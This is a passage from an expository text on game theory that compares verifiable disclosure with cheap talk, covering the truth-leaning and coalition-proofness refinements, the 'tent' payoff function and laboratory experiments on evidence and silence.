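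Suppose the seller charges a pool more than some of its members are willing to pay. These buyers get 0, and they would also get 0 by proving their values, because the seller would then charge them exactly what the good is worth to them. With a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth, they would prove their values and buy the good, so no truth-leaning equilibrium leaves buyers without it.

Almost every efficient payoff profile survives because we can take any equilibrium with finitely many pools and have the buyers who would not have bought prove their values instead. The seller's price in each pool is still optimal. He earns as much at that price as before, and he would earn less than before at a lower price because the buyers it would have attracted have left the pool. The remaining buyers gain from their purchases, so a small enough bonus does not tempt them to reveal their values.

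The buyer's expected payoff is the same as in the original equilibrium, and the seller gets the full value of the additional sales. With values uniform on [0, 1], the payoffs change as follows:

| Original pools | Original payoffs (buyer, seller) | Truth-leaning payoffs (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|
| All values together | (1/8, 1/4) | (1/8, 3/8) |
| Values above and below 1/2 | (5/32, 5/16) | (5/32, 11/32) |

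Disclosure equilibria can approximate every point in the triangle of achievable payoffs, so this construction can approximate every point on the triangle's efficient side, from (0, 1/2) to (1/4, 1/4). The test therefore determines the total payoff but not how the players divide it.

The truth-leaning test also rules out (1/8, 1/4), the only payoff profile that cheap talk supports, and all nearby profiles. Without the test, disclosure supports (1/8, 1/4) and other profiles as well. Applying it leaves the two technologies with no payoff profile in common, although both players do better in some truth-leaning equilibria than in the cheap-talk outcome.

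### Deviations by groups of types

Truth-leaning favours the receiver in the professor's game, but it can leave him with unreasonable beliefs in other games. Gieczewski and Titova give the example of a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voter. Each is equally likely to be better, and the incumbent can either prove which one is better or stay silent. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent, who cares only about re-election.

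In one equilibrium, the incumbent always stays silent and the voter re-elects him, which gives the incumbent a payoff of 1 and the voter 0.9. In another, the voter learns the truth, and the incumbent gets 0 and the voter 1. The second equilibrium requires the voter to be at least 90 percent sure, after silence, that one particular challenger is better. Otherwise, the voter would re-elect the incumbent.

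If the voter expects nobody to stay silent, she has no good reason for this belief, since both types of incumbent have the same reason to say nothing. A bonus for telling the truth does not rule out the belief, because the incumbent already reveals the truth. But the incumbent could announce, "I will stay silent whatever I know, because silence is in my interest either way." This announcement gives the voter no reason to change her prior belief, and both types gain if she understands it correctly.

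Gieczewski and Titova's coalition-proofness test rules out equilibria that such announcements would upset. It applies to senders with state-independent preferences and any kind of evidence. To check an equilibrium, we choose a payoff w and consider only the types that get less than w. A group of these types blocks the equilibrium if it can use messages that

- no other type getting less than w can send, and
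- would give every member of the group w if the receiver knew which types were using them and how.

Types that already get at least w have no reason to join the group, so it does not matter whether they could send the same messages. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can block it. A blocking group can randomise over several messages and reuse messages that some types already send, whereas the neologism test considers only one unused message at a time.

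In the incumbent's game, only silence by both types survives. But coalition-proofness does not always select the sender's best equilibrium. In another of Gieczewski and Titova's examples, a product has high or low quality and comes in version A or B, with all four combinations equally likely. The sender's payoff is

√Pr(high) − 8(Pr(A) − 1/2)²,

where the probabilities are the receiver's beliefs. The sender wants to appear to have high quality but is penalised if the receiver learns anything about the version.

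If all four types are completely vague, each gets √0.5, or about 0.707. This is a disclosure equilibrium because the receiver can attribute a proof of high quality to one particular version, which would give the sender −1. But if both high-quality types announce that they will prove "high quality" and nothing else, they each get 1 instead of 0.707, and the low-quality types get 0.

The sender's expected payoff from disclosure therefore falls to 0.5. Cheap talk still gives 0.707, because low-quality types can repeat any announcement. Disclosure also gives 0.707 without the test, so the test makes disclosure worse for the sender than cheap talk.

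### Choosing the best-paid group first

Gieczewski and Titova use their ranking of groups by payoff to build every equilibrium one group at a time:

1. Among the remaining types, find every group with messages that no other remaining type can send, and work out which common payoffs it can get.
2. Rule out payoffs above that of the previous group. Also rule out payoffs below what any remaining type could secure if the receiver were as skeptical as the evidence allows.
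3. Choose a group with one of the payoffs that are left, remove its types and repeat.

If this process removes every type, the result is an equilibrium, and every equilibrium can arise in this way. If step 3 always chooses the highest payoff available, the algorithm is greedy and produces exactly the coalition-proof equilibria. If some step chose a lower payoff, a group that could have had the higher one would block the equilibrium. Conversely, any group that could block would have been available at some step with a higher payoff than the one chosen.

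The greedy algorithm can fail. In the earlier example with two documents, type 1 can show a or b, type 2 only a, and type 3 only b. The highest payoff for any group is the 0.5 that types 1 and 2 get by showing a. But removing them leaves type 3 with 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the algorithm stops.

In the only equilibrium, type 1 gets 0.4 and type 2 gets 0, so these two can block it by agreeing to show a. The game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Small changes in the payoffs do not solve the problem, and neither do cheap-talk copies of the two documents.

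No message is available to all three types. If they could also stay silent, all three could do so, and each would get about 0.633 under Gieczewski and Titova's payoff function. This equilibrium is coalition-proof.

### When a coalition-proof equilibrium exists

With two types, a coalition-proof equilibrium always exists. Gieczewski and Titova prove that with more types, any one of the following conditions is enough:

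- The sender's payoff is a quasiconcave function of the receiver's belief, and the evidence is complete. Completeness means that if one message proves "my type is in A" and another proves "my type is in B", some message proves "my type is in A or B".
- The payoff satisfies betweenness, which means that mixing two beliefs gives a payoff between those of the two beliefs. The evidence can then take any form.
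- The evidence is complete and every message has at least as many cheap-talk copies, including itself, as there are types. The payoff then need not be quasiconcave.
- Any group can accept a lower payoff without changing its members, down to the sender's lowest possible payoff.

Under the first condition, suppose that removing the group with the highest payoff left another group that could get more. Completeness would let the two groups pool on a single message, and quasiconcavity would ensure that the pool's payoff was at least as high as the first group's. The algorithm can therefore choose the larger pool instead and avoid getting stuck.

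Cheap-talk copies extend this argument to other payoff functions, because they let a group reach the quasiconcave envelope, and the argument applies to the envelope. Copies also help with the last condition if the sender does worst when the receiver learns the type, because a group can then lower its payoff by using words that reveal more.

Betweenness holds in the games that Hart and colleagues study, where every truth-leaning equilibrium gives a coalition-proof outcome. If different pools always have different payoffs, each type gets the same payoff under both tests. The receiver does well because at least one member of any pool could get at least as much separately. In the incumbent's game, by contrast, each type gets 0 if the voter knows the truth and 1 if the two types pool, so coalition-proofness favours the sender.

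### The tent function

Gieczewski and Titova also calculate the sender's payoff when evidence is as rich as possible. As with the numbered case files, the sender can prove statements about irrelevant labels, so part of one type can pool with part of another and exclude the rest.

With two types, let p be the prior probability of type 1, and let v(q) be the sender's payoff when the receiver assigns it probability q. Suppose v has a single highest point, at a belief q* strictly between 0 and 1. As many senders as possible then pool in the proportions that create this belief. If p is below q*, all senders of type 1 join the pool, along with some of type 0, and the remaining senders of type 0 reveal their type. The pool contains a fraction p/q* of all senders, so the expected payoff is

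(p/q*) v(q*) + (1 − p/q*) v(0).

If p is above q*, the two types switch roles. As p increases, the payoff rises linearly to v(q*) and then falls linearly, which is why Gieczewski and Titova call it the tent.

The tent can be above or below the cheap-talk payoff. Consider two payoff functions:

v₁(q) = 4q(1 − q)

v₂(q) = (1 − 2|q − 1/2|)².

Both equal 0 when the receiver is certain of the type and reach their maximum of 1 at q = 1/2, so they have the same tent. At a prior of 1/4, all type 1 senders pool with an equal number of type 0 senders. Half the senders therefore get 1 and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.5.

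| Payoff function | Cheap talk | Tent | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| v₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cheap-talk payoffs here come from the quasiconcave envelope. Coalition-proofness also selects this envelope when the sender has no evidence, so the table applies the same test to both technologies. Commitment gives the concave closure, which the tent can never exceed.

With v₁, disclosure could also give the sender 0.75, because the equilibrium in which everyone is vague still exists. But all type-1 senders and a third of type-0 senders would gain by forming a separate pool with a payoff of 1, even though this leaves the others with 0. The tent therefore describes only the equilibria that the test selects in a game with maximally rich evidence, not everything that disclosure can support.

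With more types, the algorithm repeats these steps. Each time, it forms the best possible pool from the remaining types and makes that pool as large as it can, which uses up at least one type. With three types, the tent has up to six flat triangular pieces, one for each order in which the types can run out.

The tent is unique only if each set of types has a single best belief. This condition fails for the supplier with provable labels, because the customer orders three machines whenever the probability that they are reliable is at least 2/3. A supplier with reliable machines therefore sells three whether it pools with half of the unreliable cases or with none. Both outcomes are coalition-proof, but the first gives the supplier 2.25 and the second gives 1.5. Cheap talk gives 2, so the ranking of the two technologies still depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

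## What laboratory experiments show about the two technologies

The theory assumes that receivers draw the right conclusion from every message and that both players expect the same equilibrium. Economists test these assumptions by paying people, usually students, to play the games.

### One game under both message rules

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, turned the prosecutor's problem into a guessing game. The sender saw the colour of a ball drawn from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. In some versions of the experiment, the sender could say "red", say "blue" or send a blank message, whatever the ball's colour. In the others, the sender could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

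The experiment also varied how committed the sender was to a plan. The sender first chose how likely each message would be for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. After learning the colour, the sender could secretly revise it. The message came from the original plan with probability ρ and otherwise from the revised one. The theory predicts the same outcome at ρ = 0.2 as with no commitment, so the treatments with ρ = 0.2 stand in for ordinary cheap talk and disclosure.

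The predicted payoffs per round, with the sender's first, are ($0, $1.33) for cheap talk, ($0.67, $2) for disclosure and ($1.33, $1.33) for full commitment. Without commitment, the sender, like the prosecutor, should reveal nothing when messages are unverifiable and everything when they are verifiable. Commitment should increase the information revealed in the first case and reduce it in the second. When messages are unverifiable, a committed sender can promise to report some blue balls truthfully, which makes "red" believable. When they are verifiable, the sender can promise to send a blank for every red ball and half the blue ones, and the receiver is then willing to guess red after a blank.

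At ρ = 1, both rules lead the receiver to guess red for every red ball and for half the blue ones.

The experiment had 384 subjects, who each played 25 rounds of one treatment with changing partners. To measure the information sent, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. It is 1 if the messages always reveal the colour and 0 if they never change the best guess. The results come from the last ten rounds:

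| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, measured | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, measured | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Commitment moved both measures in the predicted direction, and the theory's predictions were most accurate when commitment was low. Cheap-talk senders revealed a little at ρ = 0.2, but too little to change a rational receiver's best guess about the ball's color. Such a receiver would on average have put the probability of red at 0.41 when the ball was red and 0.30 when it was blue.

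Under full commitment, the two rules should have been equivalent, but senders conveyed far more when messages were verifiable. There was a similar gap in the receivers' actual guesses, with correlations of 0.68 when messages were verifiable and 0.22 when they were not.

Receivers' mistakes explain only about a third of this gap. If senders had responded optimally to the receivers they actually faced, the measures would have been 0.75 and 0.60. The rest comes largely from senders who ignored their power to commit, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. At ρ = 0.8, about 30 percent of strategies in the unverifiable treatment were to say "red" in both stages whatever the colour, which gives receivers no information. In the verifiable treatment, the same mistake reveals nearly everything, because 33 percent of strategies were to prove red balls and send a blank for blue ones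 in both stages. A model that combines the typical strategies with random errors reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap.

### What a piece of evidence adds to words

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) started with cheap talk and added evidence in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*. The sender holds two cards, each equally likely to show any number from 1 to 9, and makes a claim about both. The hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11 in some treatments and at least 9 in others. The receiver earns one point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earns one point whenever the receiver accepts.

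In the baseline treatments, the receiver has only the sender's claim. In the other treatments, the receiver also sees one of two cards before deciding, picked either by the receiver after hearing the claim or by the sender. The sender cannot hide both cards or show both, so the unravelling argument does not apply.

Each of the 540 subjects played 30 rounds of one treatment. The game with evidence has many equilibria, and the predictions below use the one that is best for the receiver. In that equilibrium, the receiver accepts exactly the hands that contain a card of at least 7, or at least 6 when the threshold is 9. The sender's predicted payoff is the share of hands the receiver accepts.

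| Threshold | Receiver's information | Sender, predicted | Sender, measured | Receiver, predicted | Receiver, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Words only | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 11 | Words, card picked by receiver | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 11 | Words, card picked by sender | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 9 | Words only | 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 9 | Words, card picked by receiver | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
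| 9 | Words, card picked by sender | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Receivers earned significantly more with evidence in all four comparisons. It made no significant difference to either player's earnings who picked the card.

The sender's predicted payoffs follow the pattern of the prosecutor and the supplier. With a threshold of 11, most hands are bad and an uninformed receiver should reject them all, so the sender can only gain from evidence. With a threshold of 9, an uninformed receiver should accept every hand, so the sender can only lose from it. In the laboratory, senders gained about 0.1 with the threshold of 11, compared with the predicted 0.56. With the threshold of 9, they lost at most 0.03, which is not statistically significant.

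The effects were small because the cheap-talk payoffs were far from equilibrium. With a threshold of 11, receivers who had only cheap talk accepted 44 percent of hands. They would have earned more by rejecting every hand, and even more (0.63) by making the best use of the messages. Some senders admitted to bad hands and some false claims followed recognisable patterns, but receivers did not make full use of this information.

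Evidence did not make senders much more honest. With a threshold of 11, they reported 12 percent of bad hands truthfully in the baseline and between 19 and 20 percent in the two treatments with evidence, and Burdea and colleagues found no significant difference. Receivers gained mainly from seeing a card. When senders picked the card, they nearly always showed the higher one, and receivers looked at whether it was high enough. When receivers picked and the two claims differed, they checked the higher claim only about 65 percent of the time. They used the card more to test the sender's honesty, usually accepting a hand if the card matched the claim and rejecting it 95 percent of the time if it didn't.

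### Receivers who think too well of silence

Senders in the card game had to let the receiver see something, but Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested what happens when the sender can stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that senders should not gain from silence. They had good reason to do so, because many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. The senders' stated beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected a more generous response to silence withheld more.

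Receivers made this error when they did not get repeated feedback. Burdea and colleagues reviewed this experiment and two earlier ones and concluded that repetition and feedback bring play closer to full revelation.

We can work out how much a few credulous receivers would matter in the earlier game where θ is uniform on [0, 1], the sender's payoff is the action a, and the receiver's is −(a − θ)². Suppose a quarter of receivers ignore the meaning of silence and respond to it with 1/2, while the others understand it perfectly. If types below c stay silent, the others respond with c/2. Type c must be indifferent between silence and proof, so

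c = (1/4)(1/2) + (3/4)(c/2), which gives c = 0.2.

A fifth of types therefore stay silent. The sender's expected payoff rises from 0.50 under full revelation to 0.52. The receivers' average loss rises from 0 to about 0.009, compared with 0.083 if they learned nothing, and the credulous receivers bear nearly all of it. Unravelling is incomplete, but the outcome is still much closer to full revelation than to babbling.

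Silence is also harder to interpret when the sender has several things to disclose. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report instead of one. They expected receivers to be more skeptical of a sender who disclosed only one attribute, but receivers were no more skeptical than before.

### When the sender has more evidence than there is room to show

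In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared selective disclosure with silence in an experiment based on Milgrom's model of a salesman who can report only part of his data. Similarly, a newspaper can print only some of the day's stories, and an advertisement can mention only some of a product's features.

An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. Its balls carry the letters A to D, and A makes up 45 percent of the balls in the red urn but 10 percent in the yellow one. For D the percentages are reversed. The sender knows the urn's colour, privately draws N balls and can show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then states a probability that the urn is red. The sender earns one point for each percentage point of that probability, and a more accurate answer gives the receiver a better chance of winning 100 points.

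The experiment had 414 subjects, each in one of six treatments. Farina and colleagues summarised what senders showed by giving each message an average grade, counting an A as 4 and a D as 1. A ball that the sender could have shown but didn't counts as a D. The predicted correlation is between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer. The measured results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds.

| Balls drawn (N) | Balls the sender may show (K) | Predicted correlation | Share of permitted balls shown | Predicted grade | Measured grade |
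|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 66% | 2.57 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 100% | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 63% | 2.52 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.85 | 95% | 3.52 | 3.24 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.24 | 97% | 3.98 | 3.54 |

When senders could show every ball, the theory predicted that they would hide only Ds, if any, and so show at least 78 percent of balls when N was 1 and at least 73 percent when N was 3. They showed 66 and 63 percent. Subjects learned the true colour and saw all the sender's balls after every round, so feedback alone did not make senders reveal everything.

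With more balls, senders hardly ever stayed silent and mostly showed their best letters. Extra balls can at first make the messages more informative, because a sender with ten balls who can't show three good ones probably has the yellow urn. But with 50 balls, even a sender with the yellow urn has about a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of having at least one A. Nearly every sender can then send the best message, so showing a single A is almost cheap talk, even though the A is genuine.

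The departures from theory also began to resemble those in cheap-talk experiments, where senders typically reveal more than they would in equilibrium. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best letters when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. Their restraint made messages more informative than predicted, especially when N was 50.

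Receivers became more skeptical of the same message as N rose, as the theory predicts, but their answers were still too high in every treatment. Their errors were about the same size whether senders hid evidence or selected it. Selection misled receivers more overall because it was far more common. A law requiring senders to show K balls would therefore change little when N is large. Even when the sender can show every ball, such a law might not help, because the deception-averse senders convey information through what they hold back.

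### Which equilibrium people reach

These experiments offer some support for refinements that favour simple, honest behaviour. When the sender picks the card, the card game has an equilibrium in which the evidence is useless. With a threshold of 11, senders with good hands show their lower card, those with bad hands show their higher card, and the receiver rejects everyone. People did not play this way. When senders claimed a good hand and their cards differed, they showed the higher card 96 percent of the time. The receiver's best equilibrium matched 83 percent of decisions, compared with 75 percent when the receiver picked the card.

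However, receivers did not settle on a precise cutoff. When the sender claimed a good hand and the revealed card matched the claim, receivers accepted a 6 a little over 40 percent of the time and a 7 about two-thirds of the time. In the receiver's best equilibrium, receivers accept a revealed 7 but reject a 6, which gives the sender 0.56 and the receiver 0.81. In the sender's best equilibrium, they accept both cards, which gives the sender 0.69 and the receiver 0.75.

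Farina and colleagues tested a related refinement, which requires receivers to respond more favourably to better evidence. The only equilibrium that satisfies this requirement is the one in which senders show their best balls. In 90 percent of comparisons where one message was clearly better than the other, receivers' average answer was higher for the better message.

### What credulous sellers would do to monopoly pricing

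In all these games, some senders gain by proving what they know. None of the experiments tests the other main case, in which full revelation is the worst outcome for every sender. Ali and colleagues' theorem for that case relies on receivers being skeptical of messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. Receivers can learn from feedback what silence means because senders are often silent, but they can't learn much this way about messages they never see.

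In the monopoly-pricing equilibrium with two pools, buyers with values above 0.5 pay 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.6 could leave her pool by proving only that her value is at most 0.6. To deter her, the seller must charge at least 0.5 after this message. A seller who inferred only what the message proves would think all values up to 0.6 equally likely and charge 0.3, so the buyer would leave.

If every seller were this credulous and buyers could prove only upper limits, each buyer would prove the lowest limit she could and pay half her value. The buyer and seller would each get 1/4, which is the buyer's best point in the triangle of achievable payoffs. But sellers who learned from experience would realise that each buyer's limit was her exact value, and would charge that amount. The buyer would then get nothing, less than the 1/8 she gets from cheap talk. Senders in the laboratory naturally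 showed the best evidence they had, and buyers who did the same could therefore end up in the disclosure equilibrium that is worst for them.
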